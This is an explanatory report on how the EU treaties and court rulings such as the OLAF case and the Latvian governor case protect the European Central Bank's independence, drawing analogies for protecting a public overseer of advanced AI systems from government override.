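# Treaty protection of European Central Bank independence, its court tests, and what it implies for an AI overseer

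## What does it mean to protect a central bank or an AI overseer by treaty?

The European Central Bank (ECB) is the central bank of the euro, the currency that 21 European countries share. It sets interest rates without taking orders from any government. The European Union's founding treaties protect this independence, and all 27 member states must agree to change them. Many other independent public bodies are protected only by an ordinary statute, which a legislature can pass or repeal by its normal majority. A treaty rule is harder to undo, but how well it protects an institution from a determined government is less clear. The ECB's long record provides evidence on this question, which also arises for an AI overseer, meaning a public body with power to examine, delay or block the most capable AI systems.

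### What a central bank does

A central bank issues a currency and influences the terms on which people can borrow it, which economists call monetary policy. Its standard tool is the short-term interest rate at which it lends to commercial banks. When that rate goes up, banks charge more for loans, households and firms borrow and spend less, and prices rise more slowly. A cut has the opposite effect. When short-term rates are too low for further cuts to do much, a central bank can also create money to buy bonds, which lowers long-term interest rates. The ECB aims for inflation of 2% over the medium term (ECB, 2015, updated January 2026).

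The ECB was established in 1998 and is based in Frankfurt. Each member state has kept its own central bank, such as Germany's Bundesbank or the Banque de France, and those of the euro countries carry out the common monetary policy with the ECB. The member states' central banks are also the ECB's only shareholders. The ECB's Governing Council sets interest rates. It consists of the six members of the ECB's Executive Board and the 21 governors of the euro-area national central banks.

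According to *A new member at the table* (Baez Seara and Deyanova, 2026), the ECB's six board members can vote on monetary policy at every meeting, while the national governors share fifteen votes that rotate monthly. Governors from the five largest countries share four of these votes, and the other sixteen governors share eleven. In practice, they make most decisions by consensus. A government would find it hard to steer the ECB through its own governor, who is one of 27 members and in some months has no vote.

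### Why governments want the power, and why they give it up

Cheap credit briefly boosts growth and jobs, which helps a government before an election, but inflation follows later. A central bank can also create money to pay for a government's popular measures. The ECB (2017) cites both temptations as reasons to keep politicians away from monetary policy.

A less obvious argument is that even a well-meaning government does worse by keeping the power. In the speech *Central bank independence*, Bundesbank president Nagel (2026) traces this argument to the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, who in 1977 described a problem they called time inconsistency. The best plan to announce may no longer be the best one to carry out once people have acted on the announcement. Suppose unions and firms agree wages for the coming year expecting low inflation. The government can then gain by letting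 prices rise faster than it promised, because wages lag behind and firms hire more. But unions and firms can see this coming, so they don't believe the promise to begin with.

Robert Barro and David Gordon turned this into a model of monetary policy in 1983, and it is small enough to write out. Let π be actual inflation and πᵉ the inflation that the public expects. The policymaker tries to minimise

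(a/2)π² − b(π − πᵉ)

where a measures how much inflation hurts and b how much a surprise helps. Taking expectations as given, the policymaker's best choice is π = b/a. The public can do the same sum, so it expects b/a, and no surprise is left. The country ends up with inflation of b/a and nothing to show for it. Had the policymaker been able to commit to zero inflation, and had the public believed it, output would have been the same and prices stable.

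In 1985, Kenneth Rogoff proposed giving control of monetary policy to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does, which in the model means someone with a larger *a*. If the government can take back control after wages are set, its own *a* is the one that counts. The public knows this, so expected inflation returns to its earlier level. The possibility of an override is therefore enough to raise expected inflation, even if no government ever uses it. This makes the economic argument depend heavily on laws that prevent the government from taking back control.

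The evidence broadly fits the theory, although legal independence did little where governments did not honour the law. Nagel reviews the evidence from the early 1990s, when Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers found that, across sixteen OECD countries, greater legal independence went with lower inflation. Alex Cukierman and two co-authors then added poorer countries, where the relationship disappeared. It reappeared when they measured independence by how often central bank governors left office instead of by what the law said. Jung, Romelli and Farvaque, in *Do central bank reforms lead to more monetary discipline?*, study 155 countries from 1972 to 2023 and find that reforms strengthening legal independence improve both discipline and credibility.

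Some of the correlation between central bank independence and low inflation may still have another cause. As Adam Posen argued in the 1990s, countries whose citizens hate inflation may choose independent central banks and would have had low inflation anyway. Nagel, who has a stake in the answer as a central banker, accepts that the effect of independence often shrinks once economists allow for this, though in most studies it does not disappear.

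Some critics reject central bank independence altogether. According to an article from IESE Business School, Milton Friedman thought that independent central banks lacked democratic legitimacy and wanted a fixed rule instead. *The independence of Central Banks, a reductio ad impossibile* (Pohoață, Diaconașu and Negru, 2023) calls independence a "chimera", partly because inflation has causes other than money. That is true, but the argument above requires only that monetary policy affects inflation. The paper's complaint about mandates is harder to dismiss. It argues that a mandate is an incomplete contract, and that a central bank that fills in the gaps for itself gradually turns from agent into master. Critics could later point to bond purchases as a concrete case.

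### The ranks of EU law

*EU law*, a European Commission guide on the European e-Justice Portal, divides EU law into two main layers. Primary law is the higher layer and consists of the treaties, along with their protocols and annexes. The two main ones are the Treaty on European Union (TEU), which sets out the EU's aims and institutions, and the longer, more detailed Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU). One protocol, No 4, governs the ECB and the national central banks. Although it is called the ESCB Statute, it has the rank of a treaty. Secondary law ranks below primary law and includes regulations and directives, which the EU institutions can adopt and amend without changing the treaties.

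Courts can refuse to apply a national law that conflicts with EU law, so a national parliament cannot lawfully legislate away the ECB's independence. The EU's own legislature cannot do so by regulation either. Treaty changes are rare because every member country has to agree on them, according to The Brussels Times' *How the EU decides which law to use*. The last general revision, the Treaty of Lisbon, took effect in December 2009.

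The Court of Justice in Luxembourg, the EU's highest court, decides what the treaties mean. A national court that is unsure about the meaning or validity of EU law can send the Court of Justice a question, called a preliminary reference, and the Court of Justice regards its answers as final.

Some national constitutional courts do not entirely accept this. In their view, the EU has only the powers its member states have given it, and a national court may, as a last resort, find that an EU body has acted ultra vires, or beyond those powers. Germany's constitutional court did so in May 2020, ruling against the ECB over a bond programme (Federal Constitutional Court, *ECB decisions on the Public Sector Purchase Programme exceed EU competences*, press release, 2020). The Court of Justice of the European Union took the opposite position in a judgment against Poland, holding that national courts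 cannot determine the limits of EU powers on their own and may raise their doubts only through a preliminary reference (*The Polish Constitutional Court infringed several fundamental principles of EU law*, press release, 2025). The Commission can seek financial penalties against a state that ignores such a judgment, but no court has authority over both to settle which is right.

### Why government bonds became the quarrel

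A government bond is a tradable promise to repay a loan. A central bank that buys one directly from the issuing government is lending that government money. This is monetary financing, and Article 123 TFEU forbids it. A central bank can also buy the bond later from an investor, on the secondary market, in which case the money goes to the investor, not the government. But heavy buying raises bond prices, which lets the government offer a lower interest rate on the next bonds it sells. The same purchase can therefore serve monetary policy and relieve a government in trouble, and no one can tell from the trade alone which was the purpose.

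The ECB largely avoided the problem for its first decade. According to Borger (2018), in *The transformation of the euro*, it had never made targeted, outright purchases of government bonds before May 2010, when investors were losing confidence in Greece and the panic threatened to spread. On 10 May the ECB (2010) announced the Securities Markets Programme, saying that malfunctioning markets were keeping its monetary policy from reaching the economy. It bought government bonds only on the secondary market, and it drained an offsetting amount of money from the banking system so that the purchases would not loosen policy overall. *Driven by the markets*, an article in *Intereconomics*, put the purchases at €16.3 billion in the first week and slightly over €40 billion in four weeks, and reported that many observers feared national budgets would now dominate monetary policy.

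At a meeting of euro-area leaders on 7 May, three days before the announcement, the French president Nicolas Sarkozy shouted at the ECB's president, Jean-Claude Trichet, "Come on, come on, stop hesitating!" Trichet answered that the ECB would not ask for the leaders' permission. Borger's account makes it doubtful that the ECB then gave in, despite the timing. The Governing Council had in substance agreed on the purchases the evening before the meeting, at a dinner near Lisbon, without the leaders' knowledge. Trichet kept them guessing while they negotiated a rescue fund of their own, so each side was putting pressure on the other.

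Hardly anyone outside the room could have known this, and people inside it disagreed about the purchases. Axel Weber, then president of the Bundesbank, backed them at the dinner but withdrew his support by e-mail within hours. Jürgen Stark of the Executive Board also objected. Both men later resigned, and a business journalist quoted in Deutsche Welle's *ECB bigwig quits* interpreted their resignations as a demand that the ECB find a way out.

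Larger programmes followed. In her lecture *The quiet erosion of central bank independence*, ECB Executive Board member Schnabel (2026) defends purchases that calm a disorderly market but is less supportive of purchases meant to stimulate the economy. She concedes that stimulus purchases left taxpayers with losses when interest rates rose and drew central banks into arguments about who gains and who pays.

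### Entrenchment and the five routes of override

Entrenching a rule means putting it in a treaty, a constitution or other law that is harder to change than ordinary legislation. *Entrenching and Undercutting* (Perry, 2015) summarises a classification by the legal scholar Nick Barber, in which a rule may be harder to change because the legislature must use a special form of words, must wait, or must get the consent of more people or outside bodies. The EU treaties rely chiefly on consent, so a government that wants to amend them needs the other 26 to agree.

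In *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, Levinson and Sachs (2015) use "entrenchment" more broadly, to mean anything that makes political change harder than it would otherwise be. Handing a decision to an independent central bank counts if the handover is hard to retract, a condition they call "crucial, yet often overlooked". Building up a body of supporters also counts. Social Security, the American public pension scheme, has no special legal protection against repeal, yet politicians have found it very hard to cut because so many people defend it. The ECB may have both kinds of protection. Schnabel describes its autonomy as "uniquely fortified by an international treaty" and also credits a political culture that values a credible central bank. Anyone who wants to copy the treaty without the culture has to work out how much protection each provides, which is difficult.

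An override is any way in which a government defeats the decision of a protected body. There are five routes:

1. Change the law that gives the body its powers or its independence.
2. Instruct the body, or lean on its members, to decide differently.
3. Remove members who refuse, or prosecute them.
4. Cut off the money or the information that the body needs.
5. Disregard the decision, or leave the regime altogether.

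High legal rank on its own obstructs only the first route. A treaty that only created a central bank would leave a government free to dismiss the governor. Obstructing the other routes takes separate clauses, and the ECB has several: a ban on instructions, limits on dismissal, a separate budget, and the right to go to court when these rules are broken. The fifth route is harder to obstruct, because a court can declare that a state has broken the law but ultimately depends on that state to comply.

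Some kinds of influence fall outside the list. Governments choose central bank leaders, and Nagel cites research by Vasso Ioannidou and colleagues that finds these appointments have become more political even as legal protection has grown since 1980. A central bank may also feel unable to raise interest rates when a state owes so much that higher rates would threaten the state's solvency. Economists call this fiscal dominance, and a ban on instructions doesn't prevent it.

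The pressure on an AI overseer would probably come from fear of a rival. If the overseer blocks a powerful new system as too dangerous to deploy, but the government believes that a hostile state is months away from building the same thing, the government has a strong motive to overrule the overseer. Anyone who foresees this will put little trust in the overseer's power to block a system. Central banks face a similar problem, but the government in Barro and Gordon's model gains nothing by keeping its discretion, because the public anticipates the inflation, whereas a government that overrides an AI overseer could turn out to be right about the rival. It would also be acting in the name of national security, where courts tend to defer and many treaties let states out of their obligations. A treaty can ease the fear of a rival only if the rival has joined it and the other parties can check that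 it complies.

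## What do the EU treaties forbid, and how hard are they to change?

The ECB's main protection is Article 130 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), which forbids central bankers from taking orders and governments from pressuring them. Other articles protect the bank's goal, its finances and its leaders' jobs.

### Who may not instruct whom

Article 130 applies to the ECB, to every national central bank and to each member of their decision-making bodies. The members need separate mention because a government may find it easier to pressure one governor than a whole council. None of them may "seek or take instructions" from an EU institution, a member state's government or "any other body", a phrase wide enough to cover a political party, a bankers' association or a government outside the EU. The ban on *seeking* instructions restrains the central bankers themselves,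 who might welcome a minister's order as an excuse if they had to raise interest rates just before an election.

The ban covers only the work that the treaties and the ESCB Statute give these banks. The basic tasks listed in Article 127 are running monetary policy, carrying out foreign-exchange operations, managing the member states' official reserves and keeping payment systems working. A national central bank may take on other work unless the Governing Council finds by a two-thirds majority that the work interferes with the common tasks. This other work falls outside the shared system, so Article 130 does not stop a government from giving orders about it. The article also does not exempt a euro country's central bank from its duty to follow the ECB's guidelines and instructions.

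Governments and EU institutions also undertake to respect central bank independence and "not to seek to influence" the members of the banks' decision-making bodies in their tasks. Even an unsuccessful attempt is a breach. Read literally, that covers Nicolas Sarkozy's shouting at Jean-Claude Trichet in May 2010. But Article 130 carries no penalty of its own. Someone, normally the Commission, would have to sue the French government before the Court of Justice, which is a cumbersome way to deal with shouting in a closed meeting. The duty is easier to enforce when a government writes the pressure into law, for instance by requiring the central bank to consult a minister before it acts, because Article 131 obliges every member state to keep its legislation compatible with the treaties and a court can examine the text of a law.

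States outside the euro have these duties too. Article 7 of the European Union's *Statute of the European System of Central Banks* (2016) repeats Article 130 nearly word for word. Article 42 lists the provisions that do not apply to countries that have yet to adopt the euro, and Article 7 is not among them. Poland's central bank sets interest rates for the zloty under Polish law, but the Polish government may not tell it what rates to set.

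### The supporting rules

A government that cannot give the ECB orders might try to change its goal, but Article 127 makes price stability the primary objective. The ECB must also support the EU's general economic policies, but only where this does not harm price stability, so a finance minister cannot argue that growth or jobs have equal priority. The treaties do not define price stability numerically. The ECB chose its 2% target itself, so governments cannot loosen policy by raising it. This choice is also an example of a central bank filling gaps in its own mandate, a habit that Pohoață and colleagues criticize.

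Article 123 makes it illegal for a central bank to obey the instruction a government would be most tempted to give, which is to lend it money. It forbids the ECB and the national central banks to give overdrafts or any other credit to EU bodies, to central, regional or local governments, or to public undertakings, and it forbids them to buy debt directly from any of these. The ban binds even a central banker who would happily agree to lend, while Article 130 helps one who wants to refuse. State-owned banks are exempt when they borrow reserves in the ordinary way, since they would otherwise be worse off than private competitors. The ban does not mention purchases on the secondary market, and the question of how much debt a central bank may buy there later reached the Court of Justice.

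Two rules limit governments' ability to influence the six Executive Board members through reappointment or dismissal. Under Article 283, members serve a single eight-year term, so they have no second term to seek. Under Article 11.4 of the ESCB Statute, only the Court of Justice can remove them, and only if they no longer meet the conditions for the job or have committed serious misconduct. The Governing Council or the Executive Board must make the request, so a government that wants a member removed would first have to persuade that member's colleagues. Governments also have little control over pay. They appoint half of the six-member committee that proposes it, but the Governing Council decides. Article 14.2 covers the governors of national central banks separately, and their dismissal starts with a decision in their own country.

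The ECB is hard to defund because it does not depend on anyone's annual budget. Article 282 TFEU gives it legal personality, which lets it own property and go to court in its own name, and makes it independent in managing its finances. Its shareholders, the national central banks, supplied its capital and foreign reserves. Its Governing Council approves its accounts. If it makes a loss, it can draw on its own reserve fund and then, if necessary, on that year's monetary income of the euro-area central banks. No parliament votes on any of this, although the Council, made up of member states' ministers, limits increases in the ECB's capital and approves its outside auditors.

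The ECB's supply of information is less secure. It has the right to collect the statistics it needs from national authorities or directly from firms, and it can require information from the euro area's central banks. But the Council decides who has to report and how the duty is enforced, and ordinary EU legislation can amend the right to collect statistics. This hardly matters for monetary policy, because information about prices, wages and bank loans is available from many sources. It would matter much more for a body that could learn what it needed only from the people it supervised.

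### What independence does not cover: the OLAF case

The ECB soon tried to extend its independence beyond this. In the spring of 1999 the Commission created the European Anti-Fraud Office (OLAF, from its French initials) as one of its own departments. The Council and the European Parliament gave OLAF the power to investigate fraud inside every body the treaties had set up. Its investigators could enter offices unannounced, copy any document and inspect the accounts. That October the ECB adopted a decision that reserved such investigations for its own internal auditors, under a committee of three outsiders. The Commission asked the Court of Justice to annul the decision, and the Parliament, the Council and the Netherlands supported the Commission.

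According to the Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court of 10 July 2003*, the ECB argued that its independence covered everything the treaties empowered it to do, including organising its own staff. It said that an investigation, or even the threat of one, could put pressure on members of the Governing Council, and that OLAF was part of the Commission, on which OLAF's staff depended for promotion. The ECB conceded that the danger was "extremely small" in practice, but it thought that nervous financial markets made even the appearance of influence harmful. More narrowly, it argued that the EU's anti-fraud powers protected only the EU budget, from which it received nothing, and that the legislature should have consulted it before adopting the regulation.

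The Court rejected all of this. It agreed that the treaty protects the ECB from "all political pressure", but said the protection exists so that the bank can carry out its tasks, and independence in those tasks does not exempt it from the rest of EU law. The treaty's drafters had subjected the bank to judicial review and to checks by the EU's Court of Auditors, and had let the legislature amend parts of the ESCB Statute, so they can hardly have meant to exempt it from legislation altogether. The Court also noted that the treaty grants the Commission's own members independence in quite similar words, and nobody thinks the Commission is exempt from EU law.

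The ECB lost the point about OLAF itself because it had not shown how fraud inquiries would hinder its work. A protected body therefore has to prove harm to a task, and a general worry about influence is not enough. The Court also looked closely at OLAF's safeguards. OLAF's director may not take instructions from anyone, including the Commission, and needs sufficiently serious suspicions to open a case. The ECB may set conditions for inquiries on its premises, and may restrict access to sensitive material if it can prove the restriction is necessary. The ECB would have a much better case against a law that let ministers do the inspecting, because such a law would lack most of these safeguards.

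On the same day, the Court of Justice annulled a similar decision by the European Investment Bank, the EU's public lender, according to a court press release (2003). Three weeks later, the ECB issued *Judgement of the European Court of Justice on OLAF case* (2003), in which it accepted the ruling against it and promised to change its internal rules. It also quoted the passages on independence with evident approval. That was reasonable, because although the ECB had lost control over fraud inquiries, the EU's highest court had confirmed that monetary policy was off limits to politicians.

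### How to change the treaties

Article 48 of the Treaty on European Union provides two main ways to amend the treaties. Ordinary revision can change any part of them. It is easy to start, because any member state's government, the European Parliament or the Commission can send a proposal to the Council, which passes it to the European Council. There, the member states' heads of state or government can decide by a simple majority to examine it. They then call a convention of national and European parliamentarians, government leaders and Commission representatives, which agrees on a recommendation by consensus. If the change is too small to justify a convention, the leaders can skip this step with the Parliament's consent.

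After that, any single state can block the change, because a conference of governments must agree on the text by common accord and every member state must then ratify it under its own constitution. If four-fifths of them have ratified after two years and the rest have run into difficulty, the matter goes back to the European Council. The Council can discuss it, but Article 48 gives it no power to bring the change into force without the remaining states. The ECB must be consulted on institutional changes in the monetary area but has no veto.

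Simplified revision skips the convention and the conference. The European Council adopts the change unanimously, and every state must still approve it. It can use this procedure only for Part Three of the TFEU, which covers the EU's internal policies, and only if the change gives the EU no new powers.

Articles 123, 127 and 130 are all in Part Three, and weakening the ECB would not add to the EU's powers, so the leaders could, in principle, delete the ban on instructions by the shorter procedure. But the same ban would remain in Article 7 of the ESCB Statute, and Article 282, which is in a different part of the TFEU, also requires governments to respect the bank's independence. The repetition makes the rule harder to remove, because the states would need an ordinary revision to delete those other provisions.

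Some parts of the ESCB Statute are much easier to change. The whole Statute has treaty rank, but Article 129(3) TFEU lists provisions that the Parliament and the Council can amend by the procedure for ordinary EU laws, which requires only a qualified majority of governments in the Council.

| Procedure | What it can change | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary revision (Article 48(2)–(5) TEU) | Any treaty provision, including all of the ESCB Statute | All governments, then ratification by every state |
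| Simplified revision (Article 48(6) TEU) | Part Three of the TFEU, including Articles 123, 127 and 130 | All leaders in the European Council, then approval by every state |
| Special rule for voting (Article 40.2 of the ESCB Statute) | Voting rights in the Governing Council | All leaders in the European Council, then approval by every state |
| Ordinary legislation (Article 129(3) TFEU) | Sixteen provisions of the ESCB Statute: on statistics (5.1–5.3), accounts held at the central banks (17), market and credit operations (18), minimum reserves (19.1), payment systems (22), external and other operations (23 and 24), financial accounts (26), the sharing of income and profit (parts of 32 and 33) and staff (36) | The European Parliament and a qualified majority in the Council |

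The list in the last row mostly covers routine operational matters. It leaves out Article 7 on independence, Article 11 on the terms and removal of board members, Article 14 on the national central banks and their governors, and Article 21, which repeats the ban on monetary financing.

Article 18 is the exception. It lets the ECB buy and sell securities and lend to banks against collateral, so the bank's main instruments have weaker protection than its independence. A majority in the Parliament and a qualified majority of governments could rewrite the article on a proposal from the Commission. They would have to consult the ECB but could ignore its opinion. They could not use this power to order a cut in interest rates, because the Governing Council's authority over rates comes from Article 12, which is not on the list. They might, however, restrict which bonds the ECB can buy. If that left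 the bank unable to keep prices stable, the ECB could argue that the restriction conflicted with Articles 127 and 130, but after the OLAF judgment it would have to prove the harm.

### Thirty months for two sentences

The euro crisis shows how long a treaty amendment can take when the leaders of all the member states support it. At the end of October 2010, the EU's leaders agreed that the euro area needed a permanent rescue mechanism and that creating it required a limited treaty change. Belgium proposed a text on 16 December, and the European Council (2011) adopted it on 25 March 2011 by simplified revision, adding a third paragraph to Article 136 TFEU. The paragraph's two sentences allow the euro states to set up a stability mechanism to protect the euro area as a whole and require strict conditions on any help.

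The leaders hoped the amendment would be in force on 1 January 2013. The Dutch government's Treaty Database, under *European Council Decision amending Article 136*, lists each state's ratification date. Slovenia was first, in October 2011, and Germany ratified almost a year later. By mid-November 2012 only the Czech Republic had not ratified. It did so on 23 April 2013, and the amendment took effect on 1 May, thirty months after the leaders had agreed on the need for it. The Czech Republic did not use the euro, and the new paragraph placed no obligations on it, yet it kept the 26 other states waiting for more than five months. Its president, Václav Klaus, opposed the rescue mechanism and refused to sign the ratification, so the country ratified only after Miloš Zeman succeeded him in March 2013.

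An amendment that weakened the ECB would face much broader opposition and would presumably take longer, if it passed at all, so treaty change is almost useless to a government in a hurry. In the same episode, however, the euro states did not wait for the amendment. They created their rescue fund, the European Stability Mechanism, by a separate treaty among themselves, which was in force by the autumn of 2012, before the amendment was. They could do this because the fund lent the states' own money. A separate treaty could not have let the ECB lend to governments, because Article 123 would still have forbidden it.

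### Leaving

A member state that cannot get the treaties changed can leave the EU under Article 50 of the Treaty on European Union, which lets any state withdraw in accordance with its own constitution. The state notifies the European Council and negotiates the terms of its departure. The treaties stop applying to it when a withdrawal agreement takes effect or, failing that, two years after the notification, unless the departing state and all the others agree to extend the deadline. The other states do not have to approve the decision to withdraw, whereas all 27 must approve a treaty amendment.

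Neither treaty contains a procedure by which a country can return to its own currency and stay in the EU. Article 140 TFEU and Article 49 of the ESCB Statute both describe the fixing of exchange rates between the euro and the old currencies as irrevocable. A government that wanted to regain control of its interest rates lawfully would thus have to take its country out of the whole EU, including the single market, or persuade every other state to amend the treaties. It could also print its own money while still a member, but this would break EU law, under which only euro banknotes may be legal tender.

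This makes exit a poor way to defeat any particular decision of the ECB. By the time a country had left, the interest-rate rise its government opposed would be long past, and the ECB would go on setting rates for the remaining euro countries. The United Kingdom, the only state to have withdrawn, gave notice in March 2017 and left in January 2020, and it had never used the euro. Much of the reason exit is unattractive is that it means giving up the rest of the EU as well, so a country would lose far less by leaving a treaty that set up only a central bank.

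### What the treaties leave to politicians

Governments kept some control over the exchange rate. Article 219 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (2016) lets the Council conclude a formal agreement that ties the euro to a currency outside the EU, such as the dollar. The ECB would then have to defend the agreed rate by buying and selling currencies, and at times by moving interest rates, so it could no longer set interest rates purely on the basis of European prices. The Council would have to agree unanimously and consult the ECB to try to reach a consensus consistent with price stability. Without such an agreement, the Council can adopt general guidelines for exchange-rate policy by a qualified majority, but these must not compromise price stability.

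Politicians may also question the ECB and argue with it. Article 284 requires the bank to send an annual report to the Parliament, the Council, the Commission and the European Council. The ECB's president presents it to the Parliament, which can debate it, and parliamentary committees can hear the president and the other board members. The Council's president and a member of the Commission may attend Governing Council meetings without a vote, and the Council's president may submit a motion for discussion. These rights are in slight tension with the duty not to seek to influence the Governing Council's members. The best way to reconcile the two is to treat open argument through these channels as permitted and threats or private pressure as forbidden, but the articles do not state that distinction.

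Governments have the most influence over the ECB through appointments. The European Council chooses all six board members by a qualified majority, on a recommendation from the Council and after hearing the Parliament and the Governing Council. Only euro countries take part. According to The Brussels Times' *ECB succession race begins as euro area nominates two for top role* (2026), the Council's recommendation needs the support of 72% of the euro states, representing at least 65% of the euro area's population. That is sixteen of the 21 countries, so no government can push its candidate through alone. The Parliament's vote is not binding, according to The Brussels Times' *Who will choose the next European Central Bank president?* (2026), and leaders tend to bargain over the presidency together with other posts. Christine Lagarde became president in 2019 as part of a deal that also made Ursula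 von der Leyen head of the Commission.

Lagarde's departure has shown that timing can matter as much as votes. On 29 October 2026 she announced that she would leave on 7 February 2027, almost nine months before her term ends. McHugh (2026), in *ECB's president Christine Lagarde is resigning nine months early*, reported earlier speculation that she would go while Emmanuel Macron was still president of France, so that Marine Le Pen could not influence the choice of successor if she won the spring election. Lagarde herself said she wanted to speak freely on public issues, which the ECB's neutrality did not allow. Isabel Schnabel is also leaving the board in January, and the term of the chief economist, Philip Lane, ends in May.

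Xinhua's *Lagarde's early exit raises questions over ECB independence, policy outlook* (2026) reports that the German economists Marcel Fratzscher and Clemens Fuest welcomed the timing of Lagarde's exit, with Fuest pointing to the risk of a radical winning in France. Markus Ferber, a German member of the European Parliament, asked whether the ECB was making itself dependent on national election dates. The Brussels Times' *EU Council seeks Hernández de Cos as ECB president* (2026) reports that on 26 November the European Council put forward Pablo Hernández de Cos, a former governor of Spain's central bank, for the presidency, and Laurence Boone and Markus Brunnermeier for the other two seats. The European Council still had to consult the Parliament and the Governing Council before the formal decision.

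Ferber has the stronger argument, even if Fuest is right about France. A long fixed term is supposed to leave to chance which politicians pick the next president. But the treaties do not stop a president from resigning early, and the successor gets a full eight years, so a president can choose who appoints the next one by choosing when to resign. In 2026 that favoured leaders who support the ECB's independence, but a future president could time a resignation to suit governments that do not.

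## How are the heads and funds of national central banks protected?

No single government has much influence over the ECB's six Executive Board members, but the 21 national governors who also sit on the Governing Council are more exposed because they live under national law. National politicians appoint them, national police can arrest them, and national legislation can affect their banks' profits. A government that cannot change the treaties can still target its own governor or that governor's budget.

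### What national law must contain

Each member state writes its own central bank law, but Article 131 TFEU requires that law to be compatible with the treaties and the ESCB Statute. *A National Measure Annulled by the European Court of Justice* (Smits, 2020) lists four kinds of autonomy that central banks must have. Institutional autonomy makes the bank a separate legal entity, and functional autonomy lets it act without political approval. Personal autonomy protects the bank's leaders, and financial autonomy protects its money. A country cannot adopt the euro until these guarantees are sufficient, and it must keep them in place afterwards.

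Article 14.2 of the ESCB Statute protects the governors of national central banks. A governor's term must last at least five years. The state may dismiss a governor only for serious misconduct or if he "no longer fulfils the conditions required for the performance of his duties", which covers incapacity but not a disagreement over interest rates. The same grounds apply to Executive Board members, but national authorities decide whether to dismiss a governor, and the Court of Justice only reviews the decision afterwards.

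The governor or the Governing Council can bring the case within two months. Smits argued in 1997 that the Governing Council's right to sue was valuable because the bank's independence then does not depend on one governor's willingness to challenge the authority that appointed them.

This protection against removal has gaps. Unlike Executive Board members, governors can be reappointed, so one who wants another term has a reason to please the government. Article 14.2 also covers only the governor. Under Latvian law, for example, a dismissed vice-governor has to challenge the dismissal in a national administrative court, even though the vice-governor may run the bank when the governor is absent.

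### The suspension of Latvia's governor

The right to sue over a governor's dismissal entered EU law in 1993, and the Court of Justice did not rule on it for 25 years. On 17 February 2018, Latvia's Anti-Corruption Office arrested Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, the governor of the Bank of Latvia, on suspicion of soliciting and accepting a bribe to help Trasta Komercbanka, a private bank. The bank had allegedly laundered money, and the ECB had withdrawn its licence in 2016. Two days later the office released him on payment of a surety but forbade him to act as governor or to leave Latvia without permission. A Riga judge dismissed his complaint the following week.

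Rimšēvičs sued Latvia in the Court of Justice in March, and the ECB did so in April. By July, Latvia's seat on the ECB's Governing Council had been empty for five months. That month the Court's vice-president ordered Latvia to let Rimšēvičs appoint an alternate while the case continued, because a long absence could do the ECB "serious and irreparable damage".

Latvia argued that it had not removed the governor, because only its parliament could dismiss him. It said the ban was a temporary measure to protect the investigation, and that a vice-governor with the same legal guarantees could do the job in the meantime.

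The Court rejected this view on 26 February 2019. It held that even a temporary ban puts pressure on a governor, especially if the authorities can lift it when they like the governor's conduct. A government could also impose one temporary ban after another and never face review. The dates in this case supported that worry, because Latvian law allowed such a ban to last 22 months, so this one could have run until 19 December 2019, two days before Rimšēvičs's term ended.

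Juliane Kokott, the Advocate General who advised the Court, had reached the same conclusion. She added in *Opinion of Advocate General Kokott delivered on 19 December 2018* (Kokott, 2018) that it made no difference whether the Bank of Latvia ran smoothly without its governor, because Article 14.2 protects the governor's personal independence as well as the bank's daily work.

### Why the Court struck down a national act

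Kokott and the Court disagreed about the remedy. When a national measure breaks EU law, the Court of Justice normally declares the breach and leaves the state to correct it. Neither Rimšēvičs nor the ECB had asked for more than a declaration. Kokott thought annulling a national act would be an "extremely serious interference" in a state's own affairs, and that the treaties would have to authorise it expressly.

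She also looked at how the clause was drafted. The heads of the national central banks had drafted the ESCB Statute only in English, and their text allowed a dismissal to "be referred to the Court of Justice". The French version refers to an action *against* the dismissal, which sounds more like annulment, but Kokott attributed the difference to translation.

The Court annulled the ban anyway. It pointed out that Article 14.2 sets the same two-month limit as the ordinary action for annulling EU acts and uses some of the same wording. Its stronger reason was practical. The Latvian authorities would have had to carry out a declaration, and the clause exists to protect governors from national authorities. The Court justified the exception by calling the system of central banks "a novel legal construct", in which national and EU institutions work so closely together that their legal orders are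 less distinct than usual.

Annulment makes it harder for a government to defeat a ruling by delaying. Once the Court had ruled, the ban no longer existed in law, so Latvia did not have to pass or repeal anything for Rimšēvičs to return to work. Anyone who kept him out would have been acting without legal authority.

Daniel Sarmiento, a lawyer for the ECB in the case, called the judgment a crossing of the Rubicon and expected similar rulings in other areas where EU and national bodies work together. Smits welcomes the judgment but is not yet convinced that such rulings will follow. His caution seems right, because the Court relied heavily on the unusual structure of the central bank system and on a clause written for governors. Other independent bodies can't assume that the Court would annul a national act to protect them.

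### The evidence that Latvia did not send

The Court accepted that a state may have to suspend a governor during a criminal investigation, for instance to stop him from obstructing it. The Court asked only whether there were "sufficient indications" of serious misconduct. Kokott had proposed a stricter test, under which the evidence had to firmly convince the Court that the alleged acts took place.

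Latvia failed both tests. It sent no evidence with its written pleadings. At the hearing in September 2018, the Court gave it eight days to produce evidence to justify the suspension, and Latvia sent 44 documents totalling about 270 pages. According to Kokott, these were mostly procedural papers and official correspondence, some of it in duplicate, and included several requests for translation. The Anti-Corruption Office had listed telephone recordings, witness statements and seized objects as its evidence, but Latvia sent none of these.

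Latvia cited the secrecy of the investigation. The Court had said at the hearing that it could sometimes receive evidence in confidence, and the ECB had offered to waive its right to see the file, but Latvia accepted neither suggestion. A late offer of further, unspecified evidence had no effect. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court annuls the decision suspending the Governor of the Central Bank* (2019) explains that the judges therefore ruled on what Latvia had failed to show, without deciding whether Rimšēvičs was guilty.

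The Court annulled only the ban on acting as governor. It did not rule on the travel restriction, although Kokott would have counted it as part of the removal to the extent that it kept the governor from meetings in Frankfurt. The case took almost a year even under an expedited procedure, so a government could still have kept a governor from taking part in one important vote.

### Does the treaty shield suspected criminals?

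An obvious objection to the ruling is that it put a suspected criminal back in charge of a central bank. Costa (2019) found it rather unexpected and stressed public concern about corruption and money laundering in national government. Latvia had warned the judges that hearing the case at all would in effect give governors criminal immunity. They replied that the investigation and any trial remained matters for Latvia, and that proven corruption would be serious misconduct under Article 14.2.

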